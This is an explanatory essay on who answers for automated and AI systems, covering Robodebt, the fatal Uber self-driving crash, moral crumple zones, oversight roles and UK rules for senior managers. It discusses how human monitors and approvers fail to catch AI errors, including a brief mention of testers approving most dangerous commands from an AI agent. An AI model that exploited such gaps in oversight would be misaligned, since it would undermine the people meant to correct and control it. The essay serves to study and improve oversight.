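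In early 2017, after the press reported many wrong debts and a suicide, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, examined the scheme. Officials gave him new internal legal advice that supported averaging. When he pressed for the earlier advice, they falsely told him that the scheme had changed since then. A law firm concluded in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible, but officials left its advice in draft and did not act on it. The government did not stop raising debts based solely on averaging until November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence.

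The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. Victims who had brought a class action received about $112 million in 2022, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the Federal Court approved another $475 million on 23 June 2026. According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 registered claimants will share that sum, and the scheme's total cost to the government is more than $2.4 billion. The budget package that included the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

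### Who answered for Robodebt

In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission described a rushed scheme that nobody had tested properly, and "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal its lack of a legal basis. It called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, in a passage that IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes. It also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not make the obvious enquiries, as Pearls and Irritations' *Ministerial responsibilities and Robodebt* recounts.

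The Royal Commission referred six people, including Morrison, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In June 2024, the anti-corruption commission declined to investigate. *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (Robertson, 2025) summarises its reasoning as being that an investigation would not add value in the public interest. The commission did investigate after its inspector and a former High Court judge reviewed that decision. In March 2026, it found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

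The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer the two people it found corrupt for prosecution, because their key admissions are not admissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the commission attributed Morrison's failure to recognise misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. Two forums therefore reached different verdicts on the same minister because one applied the standard of ministerial responsibility and the other that of corruption, which is an example of Bovens's problem of many eyes.

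Both corruption findings concern what officials told other people about averaging, not the decision to use it. The anti-corruption commission had limited itself to particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018. Other officials faced possible discipline, and Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that 16 people were referred to the Australian Public Service Commission. But an official who openly recommended averaging and sincerely believed it lawful could have caused the same debts without misleading anybody.

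### Correcting cases without changing the rule

Robodebt's victims could appeal to a tribunal, and some won. Tribunal members set aside debts because averaging alone could not show what a person had earned. The department recalculated those people's debts as the tribunal directed but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal the decisions, though an appeal might have led to a ruling on the rule itself. Few people knew about the decisions because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

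Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls this kind of arrangement the "oversight fallacy", in which organisations attach accountability to visible outcomes but not to the earlier choices that produced them. He argues that many troubling outcomes occur when a system works exactly as its designers intended, so a person who reviews the outputs sees the effects but not their cause. Santoro writes about AI systems that pursue objectives and adjust themselves, and his main example is an imaginary city whose software gradually shifts investment towards prosperous districts without making any single decision that is clearly wrong. Robodebt's software was far simpler, but the tribunal appeals had the same weakness.

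Santoro wants governments to set limits in advance on what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone, and when someone must pause or revise it. He would also make vendors demonstrate those limits before they win a contract. Somebody would then have to authorise these choices earlier, but they would still need an honest description of the rule, and Cabinet did not get one.

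Later review can sometimes address the rule itself, however, as it eventually did in Australia. Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. The second case ended with a declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt. An appeal therefore changes a designer's choice only if its result applies beyond the person who brought it, and an organisation that wants to keep its rule has a reason to settle with the few people who complain.

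Rules in software are also easier to inspect and correct than the judgement of scattered officials. Nobody had to write down that girls needed smaller grants because they could sew, so a critic would have had to compare many separate decisions to discover it. Critics can read a written rule, and one correction fixes it everywhere. Once the Australian government gave up averaging, it could identify the debts that depended on it and refund them together. If hundreds of officials had made the same number of mistakes for different reasons, someone would probably have had to reopen every file.

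This advantage exists only if an inspector can find the rule. In the child-benefit and tax systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, programmers had added to old software for years and had built parts of the rules into the online forms. The decision rules were "virtually untraceable", and even the agencies' IT experts could not isolate them. Machine-learning systems pose a different difficulty, because an inspector can easily read a threshold of 40 but has to test the system to find out which payments score 39.

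The inspector also needs to know what to compare the rule with. In 2017 the Ombudsman examined Robodebt's business rules and concluded that they accurately reflected the law, but he had received a false account of the legal advice. Ministers then cited his report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. A flawed inspection can therefore make a bad rule harder to challenge.

Bovens and Zouridis proposed several safeguards in 2002, and Robodebt gives some idea of how each might have worked. They wanted every introduction of new rules to include a review of the policy choices involved in turning those rules into software. Such a review might have disclosed the use of averaging before Cabinet voted, if officials had described it truthfully. They also wanted agencies to put their decision trees and checklists online. Welfare groups understood what was wrong with averaging by December 2016,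 and publication could have let them object before the first letters went out.

Their other main proposal was hardship clauses, which let citizens raise circumstances that the software ignores, and panels of customers to point out unjust results. The panels could have helped in Robodebt, but a hardship clause alone probably would not have, because recipients already had a right to contest the figure and many did not or could not use it.

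Two decades later, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made similar recommendations. It asked departments to tell people in plain language when they use automated decision-making and to make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation go to Cabinet ministers with the proposal, and that officials document the basis for their assumptions. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023), the government accepted in November 2023 that it should create a legal framework for automation and give a public body the power to audit automated decisions.

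### When one architect is responsible for more

In private companies, AI is widening the reach of individual designers. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (Van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a 90-minute discussion among 22 people at a conference in Germany in July 2026. Software architects decide how to divide a system into parts and how the parts work together. Participants said that one architect can manage a larger share of a system than before when AI agents do much of the design and programming. One participant saw this as the latest step in a long history of architects moving up a level of abstraction and taking on responsibility at that level.

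At that level, the architect mostly works on what participants called the harness, meaning everything around the language model that instructs it, supplies it with the company's standards and checks its output. A person with no training can now generate an application from a rough description without thinking about its structure. The structure then comes from the harness, and as one participant put it, "whoever did the harness, did the architecture". The builder of a harness makes design decisions for applications she may never see, much as the designers of the Dutch grant system made decisions for students they never met.

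Participants disagreed about how much architects have to understand. One argued that architects remain fully responsible for a component without knowing what goes on inside it, as long as it is well contained and they can measure its behaviour from outside. That is reasonable for a component with clear limits, but harder to defend for the harness itself because, as another participant pointed out, nobody knows how to assure its quality. Engineers can only judge the harness by its output, and good output may just mean that the task was easy or the model capable. The group also worried about "cognitive debt", the gradual loss of understanding when people accept AI-assisted decisions without thinking them through. Architects' power over the system could therefore grow while their knowledge of it shrinks, and effective oversight requires both.

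The discussion shows how some reflective practitioners see their work, but it doesn't measure how far anyone's responsibilities have grown. Of the 18 participants who completed a questionnaire, 12 were academics and five used AI only occasionally. One vocal participant introduced most of the ideas about harnesses.

The group agreed that a human must always be accountable. A participant who spoke as a lawyer wanted one person "who I can punish". But another doubted that people would accept a single person answering for everything in a very large system. This participant thought that either the company supplying the AI would have to pay for the damage, or the company using it would have to employ enough people to really oversee it.

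## Operators who are responsible without the power to change the system

After a failure, the operator is usually the easiest person to find because they were on duty when it happened. Built-in oversight keeps operators on duty but changes what they can see and decide.

Suppose the software at the payment firm drafts 600 payments a day and holds 30 for the operator. He has more time for each draft than the clerk had, but nearly all of his are awkward, such as when a supplier has changed its bank details or two invoices carry the same number. The clerk could often settle such questions from memory because she saw every supplier's ordinary invoices all year. The software now releases the ordinary payments without him, so he has less to compare the odd ones with. At the end of the month he signs a statement that the firm has checked its payments properly, including the 570 a day he never saw.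 He cannot change the threshold for holding payments, and refusing to sign would not recover any money. Sterz and colleagues call a choice like that refusal a pseudo-option because it only seems to give the overseer influence, and one of their examples is a stop button that doesn't work.

The job may also become harder to do well over time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in their framework for human oversight, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, that people who rely on AI get less practice and feedback, and so may lose the expertise they need to oversee it.

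### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over the system. The technology then keeps its reputation. Elish calls the operator's position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash so that the driver doesn't take the full force. The operators in her main examples did make mistakes, but other people had created the conditions for those mistakes.

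At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. It came out later that a clogged pipe involved in the accident had caused trouble for weeks, and that managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

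Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two fairly junior pilots in control who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. The stall warning made things worse. It stopped when the nose was extremely high, because the computer treated the readings as invalid, and it sounded again whenever a pilot lowered the nose to a safer angle.

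Elish's point about certification applies to built-in oversight. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the software has still met its standard, so the failure is counted as the pilot's. Similarly, an escalation trigger can count as working correctly once it has alerted the operator, even if the operator could do nothing useful with the alert.

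Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Press reports blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault. She expects crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident.

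### The death of Elaine Herzberg

KPBS (2019) reported that a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates the causes of accidents and does not assign blame. According to the report, the car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for nearly a third of that time.

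| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now normally see her |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The software concludes that a collision is imminent and holds back its brakes for one second |
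| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, but the software does not make an emergency stop because it can no longer avoid the crash |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer away |

Several of Uber's design choices contributed to this sequence. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, each time without using her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. It also could not anticipate pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms and the operator could take over if the danger was real. They had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

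Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. In autumn 2017 it gave both tasks to a single operator, which let it run more cars. It said a new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

With the second person gone, nobody else in the car could see what the operator was doing. A camera filmed each operator, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash. She had never received a reprimand, and Uber had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The division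 running the tests had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

Arizona did not examine the safety of automated-vehicle tests before allowing them on its roads, and it still had no process for doing so when the NTSB reported 20 months after the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their inattention, the state's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

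Only the operator faced criminal charges over the death. In March 2019, prosecutors said they found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

### Does the operator fit the description?

Elish discussed the crash before the NTSB had finished its investigation, when charges against the operator were only a possibility, and treated it as a likely crumple zone. Later evidence makes the operator look considerably worse. The operator told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse and had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the records contradicted her on both points. Watching a show at the wheel broke Uber's rules and an Arizona law on screens in cars. She had working brakes and a clear view.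 The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, so it is hard to say that she couldn't have prevented the death.

One possible defence is that the job wore down her attention. Sterz and colleagues, who require an overseer to have self-control, describe a job overseeing autonomous vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The operator had driven this route in autonomous mode 73 times, and the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. This explains a good deal, but a television show was already playing before the car reached the public road, which is different from her mind wandering during dull work.

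Her breach of duty settles whether she deserved blame, but not whether she also took blame that belonged to others. Uber had caught 18 operators using their phones, so by Thompson's test it could not call another case unforeseeable. It still relied on one operator's attention at the moment when its software would not brake.

Uber later made its tests safer through changes that the operator had no power to make. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radar to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also let its own system brake to reduce the force of unavoidable crashes, put a second operator back in the car and monitored operators' attention in real time. Fortune reported that Uber told the NTSB its new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact. The crumple-zone reading fails as a defence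 of the operator, but it describes the outcome in the criminal courts fairly well.

Experiments suggest that the public may divide blame in a similar way. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, participants put more blame on that one, even if it was the machine, which counts against any claim that people always blame the human. When both had made errors, as in Tempe, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. The researchers worried that juries could therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation. However, participants judged short invented stories, and a court that hears weeks of evidence about braking software might reach a different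 view.

### Unclear roles and conflicting roles

The Tempe operator knew what her job required. Many people in oversight posts do not, a problem organisational psychologists were studying long before AI. In *Organizational Stress*, Kahn, Wolfe and colleagues (1964) traced role ambiguity to missing information about what others expect, how to meet those expectations, and the consequences of meeting or failing to meet them. Role conflict, by contrast, arises when a person faces demands that are clear but incompatible.

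Most later research has measured role conflict and role ambiguity with a questionnaire from Rizzo, House and Lirtzman's *Role Conflict and Ambiguity in Complex Organizations* (1970). Respondents rate how far each statement applies to them. The ambiguity statements cover whether they know their responsibilities, what others expect of them and how much authority they have, and low scores indicate ambiguity. The conflict statements include incompatible requests from different people and assignments without the resources to complete them. Critics have objected that the ambiguity statements describe pleasant conditions and the conflict statements unpleasant ones, so part of the difference between the two scales may come from the wording.

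Jackson and Schuler's 1985 meta-analysis linked role ambiguity and role conflict to lower job satisfaction and greater tension. In 2000, Tubre and Collins estimated correlations with job performance of −0.21 for ambiguity and −0.07 for conflict. Neither correlation is large, and a correlation can't show that ambiguity causes poor work, since people who are struggling may also feel less sure of what their managers want.

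At the payment firm, the operator's role is ambiguous if nobody has told him whether he is responsible for payments that scored below 40. His duties conflict if his manager wants him both to clear the queue by five o'clock and to investigate every changed bank account. Sterz and colleagues describe a human-resources manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the AI system that ranks them. If she can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, she cannot fully do both.

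Neither concept captures the crumple zone itself. An operator who knows he has no authority over the threshold would report no ambiguity about that in Rizzo and colleagues' questionnaire. Clear job descriptions are useful, but a firm could still write a clear one that makes him answer for things he cannot change.

### Three months of overseeing a teaching assistant

There are few long-term studies of what oversight work is like. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course, where an AI assistant helped the 159 students with exercises. Besides teaching and marking, the tutors read anonymised logs of the students' conversations with the assistant and wrote comments on how it should have behaved, covering at least five conversations a week. The researchers sat in on weekly meetings,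 ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

The tutors had a manageable workload and plenty of freedom in how they did the task, but it troubled them that they couldn't tell whether it did any good. The lecturer wanted to judge the quality of their comments before letting the comments affect students, so the assistant's instructions changed in response only once, in week nine. Tutors described the task as boring and repetitive, and one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They brought it up less and less in their meetings as the term went on.

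The tutors also didn't know what they were aiming for. One noticed themselves treating something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Several wanted a common standard.

The researchers added features to the tutors' software in the last few weeks. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to read, and a shared page let them discuss interesting ones. Tutors liked both, and seven of the eight rated their sense of mastery higher afterwards. But the tutors were still unsure whether their comments mattered.

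Faas and colleagues argue that a better interface could not have made up for the missing standard. Somebody had to decide how the assistant should behave and take responsibility for that decision. Until then, each tutor made the choice alone in each conversation, much like the permission checkers who had to guess at unwritten rules. The study covered eight participants in one course with fairly low stakes, so it can't establish how common these difficulties are. But it does show that they can arise among capable people with a light workload, which means time pressure and approval fatigue are not the only reasons oversight roles fail.

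### What an oversight post needs

Ben Green would see examples like these as a reason to doubt the rules that create such posts. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. It finds that the policies assume people can catch bad decisions, which the evidence mostly doesn't support. People defer to faulty recommendations and override good ones. The policies can then do harm, because having a human involved makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies avoid answering for it. Before an agency could adopt an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and he would give the public a chance to review and approve both.

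Gaube and colleagues accept much of this, citing Green on the illusion of control and Elish on overseers who become scapegoats, but they think better-designed oversight can reduce both risks. Their framework divides oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI system's report on one patient. In the systemic layer, developers look for patterns across many patients and retrain the system. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces regulations and contracts, and may require the retraining. The radiologist can't retrain the system, but she can report problems to people who can.

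This partly addresses the crumple zone problem. Operators do not need the power to change the system as long as they can reach someone who has it and who is required to respond. The requirement to respond is easy to neglect. The tutors had a channel for sending comments, but for most of the term they received no reply through it.

Gaube and colleagues list what overseers need in order to notice a problem and act on it, and their list overlaps with Sterz and colleagues' conditions. Combined, the two lists contain roughly four requirements, which the Tempe operator and the tutors met to very different degrees.

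| Requirement | What it involves | Tempe operator | Tutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Permission and a working means to intervene, or a route to someone who has them | Could brake and steer; could not change the software or staffing | Could comment; the assistant changed once |
| Information | Signs of trouble that the overseer can see and interpret | Clear view of the road | Full conversation logs, but no agreed standard |
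| Time | Long enough to notice, decide and act | About two seconds after the curve | Ample |
| Motive | A reason to keep paying attention, without conflicting duties | Monotonous work and little supervision | Little visible effect on students |

Motive is the one requirement that accountability itself can strengthen or weaken. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. But if an overseer has to write a report every time she overrides the system, but not when she agrees with it, she may let through an output she knows is wrong. An organisation could avoid this by also asking her to explain a sample of the outputs she accepted.

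None of this refutes Green. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on four cases: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what revealed that two appointed overseers might each leave a problem to the other. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that posts designed this way prevent more harm. Sterz and colleagues describe the wider research as mixed. Operators have caught automated errors in some studies, but remedies such as training and displaying the system's confidence have helped inconsistently. An organisation that wants to rely on its overseers would therefore have to test them, for instance by planting known errors and counting how many they catch.

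The payment firm's operator would miss every error planted among the 570 payments a day that the software releases on its own, no matter how well the firm trained or motivated him. If anyone signs for those payments each month, it should be the analyst, who can sample them and change the threshold.

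## Executives who must answer for systems they do not see working

The analyst at the payment firm can sample released payments and change the threshold, but the finance director decides whether to hire a second operator and how much fraud the firm will tolerate. He approved the arrangement based on the March test, and he has probably never watched the software hold a draft.

Executives decide whether to deploy a system, when it has to be ready, how many people will run it and how much risk the organisation will accept. Everyone below them works within those choices. When Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, no operator had the authority to reverse the change. The finance director has similar power over the payment system, but he uses it only a few times a year, at an approval or a budget meeting. In between, he relies on what other people report to him.

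### How information thins on its way up

Suppose the payment software releases about 12,000 payments in November, and twelve of them, for $4,000 each, go to fake suppliers. The finance director's dashboard tracks disputed payments, because the analyst could count those easily. It shows nothing unusual, since a fake supplier who gets paid has no reason to dispute the payment.

In December an auditor finds the twelve fraudulent payments. They make up 0.1% of the 12,000 payments released, so the next dashboard shows that 99.9% were sound. But only 60 of the 12,000 were first payments to new suppliers, and all twelve frauds were among them, which means one new supplier in five was fake. Both figures are correct, but the finance director would act on the one-in-five figure and probably not on the 99.9%.

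Nobody in this example hides anything. An executive responsible for forty systems can't read forty logs, so somebody has to summarise them, usually with averages. The summary loses the kind of pattern that inspection is meant to find. The analyst who set the threshold may also have designed the dashboard, in which case the executive sees her work through measures she chose. People can also withhold information deliberately, as Australian officials did when they left any mention of income averaging out of the Robodebt proposal that went to Cabinet.

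The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, noticed a related problem when it looked at how firms use the most advanced AI models to defend against cyber attacks. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), it reported that risk committees and senior leaders may need a clearer view of how those models affect the firm's list of known weaknesses, its repairs and its dependence on suppliers. It also told firms to consider who owns decisions about using the models.

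### The Senior Managers Regime

Most law on corporate failure deals with the company. UK financial regulation also makes named individuals responsible, which makes it the best-developed test of whether executives can answer for systems they rarely see. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime was the response to this version of the problem of many hands. It began with banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. The FCA enforces it together with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

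*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report to the FCA's board on AI in retail finance, describes a regime in which a firm divides responsibility for its main areas of business among senior managers and asks the regulator to approve them. Each manager has a Statement of Responsibilities, a formal document that sets out what they answer for. The firm writes it before anything goes wrong, so a regulator investigating a failure can begin with the manager named as responsible.

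To hold a named senior manager liable under the statutory duty of responsibility in the Financial Services and Markets Act, the regulator must prove that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, that the manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach occurred, and that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

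"Reasonable steps" is a standard, much like reasonable care in negligence law. The FCA's general guidance says it will consider, among other things, what the manager knew or ought to have known, whether they delegated to a suitable person and monitored the result, and how they responded to signs of trouble. The FCA also says it will judge managers by what was reasonable at the time, without hindsight. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi of the consultancy PA Consulting point out that the regime never required senior managers to do everything themselves, and already allows for delegation, outsourcing and complex technology.

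If the payment firm were a bank and its finance director the responsible senior manager, the twelve frauds would not alone prove misconduct by him. The regulator would first have to show that the bank's controls broke a rule, and would then ask what he had done about those controls. He delegated the threshold to a competent analyst, which counts in his favour. But he never asked what happened to payments scoring below 40, and a regulator might well think someone in his position should have.

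No senior manager post covers AI specifically, and during the Treasury Committee's inquiry the FCA and the PRA maintained that firms did not need one. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention in many firms to fall on the head of operations, whose job normally includes technology, though it notes that many people may help approve, introduce and maintain an AI tool. The weakness of this allocation is that the head of lending may want the system, set its targets and benefit from its speed, while the head of operations answers for it.

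In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a Bank of England and FCA survey published in November 2024, 84% of financial firms reported an accountable person for their AI framework. For individual uses of AI, 72% said that executive leadership was accountable. But most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies. Their responsibilities may be separate, since one person can answer for the overall policy and another for a particular model, but a firm that truthfully reports an accountable person can still face a dispute over who was accountable for a particular failure.

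In the same survey, 46% of firms rated their own understanding of the AI they used as partial, and 34% rated it as complete. Few of the systems they described made decisions alone. Mills reports that by 2026, more than half of the respondents in an international industry survey were piloting or deploying AI agents, which had been effectively absent from related surveys two years earlier.

### What regulators told senior managers in 2026

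Before 2026, the FCA held that its existing rules were enough. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported in December that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, had told Reuters the FCA would use the regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents.

In January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises financial regulators, described this as a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the committee's main request was that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publish practical guidance by the end of the year on its consumer protection rules and on the level of accountability and assurance it expected. Lawyers wanted similar guidance. In *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, Davidson (2026)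 reported their concern that gaps in the rules could leave managers liable for AI failings.

The Mills Review followed in July. Its author, Sheldon Mills, drew on 140 written submissions and sorted uses of AI into five modes according to what the human does. (His "operator" is simply someone who uses AI as a tool, and has nothing to do with the operator who handles alerts.)

| Human role | What the AI does | How Mills rates the Senior Managers Regime |
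|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps with a defined task on request | Works effectively |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the human | Works effectively |
| Consultant | Recommends, while the human decides | Works effectively, though the human may need to challenge the AI's output |
| Approver | Prepares actions, which the human authorises | Increasingly complex, because the process is harder to oversee |
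| Observer | Acts continuously within limits set in advance, while the human monitors | Under pressure, because meaningful human control is hard to demonstrate |

Built-in oversight mostly belongs in the last row, where Mills finds the greatest strain. A single system can also fall into two rows. The payment firm's operator is an approver for the drafts that the software holds, but the firm has at best an observer for the rest.

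Mills may put too much trust in human approval. He recognises the limits of human review but still treats approval as less of a problem for the regime than observation. The testers in Anthropic's experiment acted as approvers and let through most of the dangerous commands. A senior manager who relied on approvals like those would have very little control over the system, even though the record would clearly show human control.

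Mills's conclusions about observers are also in tension. In his summary of the regime, he describes accountability in that mode as still clear, only "harder to exercise". In his fuller discussion, citing Santoni de Sio and Mecacci on responsibility gaps, he concedes that regulators might be unable to identify who was responsible in practice, or that the responsible people might be unable to exercise meaningful control. Both can be true if "clear" means only that a document names someone, but the accountability gap remains if that person could not have prevented the harm.

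Mills nevertheless advised keeping the regime, and no firm that responded to him argued for changing its model of accountability. He thought that future models might be less opaque and that better testing tools could help managers. In the meantime, he recommended that the FCA clarify how managers can demonstrate reasonable steps. He also said firms should have to monitor how systems behave, keep testing them after launch, detect when they move outside expected limits, and have a process for responding. These requirements usefully outline what a manager could ask for, although Mills left the FCA to decide whether to adopt them. The FCA welcomed the review and called its reliance on the regime "critical" to keeping pace with change.

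The FCA had already said that, instead of new rules, it would publish examples covering matters such as how firms test models and monitor outcomes. It published these on 19 October as *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement from its supervision, its work with industry and its AI testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, identifies three subjects: treatment of customers (especially vulnerable ones), governance and accountability, and resilience to disruption. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, highlights another concern, that firms may rely too heavily on their AI suppliers.

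The October paper therefore affects senior managers through duties they already have. Latham & Watkins expected supervisors to look more closely, so it advised firms to compare each use of AI with the good and poor examples, be ready to prove that they meet the FCA's expectations, and keep reviewing their approach. A manager who had never asked for a list of the firm's AI systems would first have to ask for one.

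The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations on AI agents for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA told senior managers that they and the business remain responsible for the firm's regulatory obligations when it uses such agents.

That reminder settles who has to answer, but not how much checking is enough, which was the difficulty firms had raised with Mills. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, had already complained about the October paper. According to the summary of his view in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), the paper sheds little light on what the regulator expects, and AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability. He wrote six days before the statement on agents, so his criticism does not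 cover it.

The criticism is strongest on "reasonable steps". The general guidance is that managers should supervise what they delegate, but a finance director needs to know whether supervising 12,000 released payments means sampling 20 or 2,000, and whether to sample monthly or after every model update. For an open standard, this kind of detail normally comes from decided cases, and there are few of them.

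Still, if the FCA announced that sampling 200 payments was enough, firms would sample 200 even if their risks called for many more. The industry has not agreed on what it wants. TheCityUK, which represents UK financial and professional services, told the Mills Review that its members wanted clarity about particular uses of AI. Some favoured non-binding worked examples, while others wanted the FCA to clarify only well-defined problems for which there was evidence.

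### What the regime has changed

Managers who know they will have to explain a system have a reason to ask about it beforehand. Fining the firm gives them a weaker incentive because shareholders pay, and Mills worried that firms racing to adopt AI might come to treat such fines as a cost of growth. Personal accountability makes that harder, because the executive who wants the growth also risks a penalty. A statement written in advance also makes it somewhat easier to judge each person by their actual contribution, as Bovens preferred, because the regulator knows where to begin.

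Some evidence suggests that behaviour has changed. When the PRA evaluated the regime in December 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on how individuals behaved. It probably had some effect, given how much time firms spent deciding who was responsible for what. But the firms were giving their supervisor an opinion of its own rules, and the survey could not measure how many failures the regime had prevented.

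Regulators fined only a handful of senior managers in the first seven years, so enforcement offers limited evidence. In 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter. The fine was for his own conduct, not for a failure of supervision.

Carlos Abarca was chief information officer at TSB when the bank moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. The platform failed at once, and customers had trouble with their accounts for months. TSB had outsourced the work to a technology company owned by its Spanish parent. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022, and in April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed the outsourcing properly. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready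 without doing enough to check them.

The PRA expected Abarca to test what other people told him about the software, not to find its faults himself. An executive can test those claims without being able to read the code, which answers part of the objection that the regime holds people liable for systems they don't understand. The finance director doesn't need to know how the model arrived at a score of 31 to ask what the dashboard leaves out, who last looked at the payments below the threshold, and what they found.

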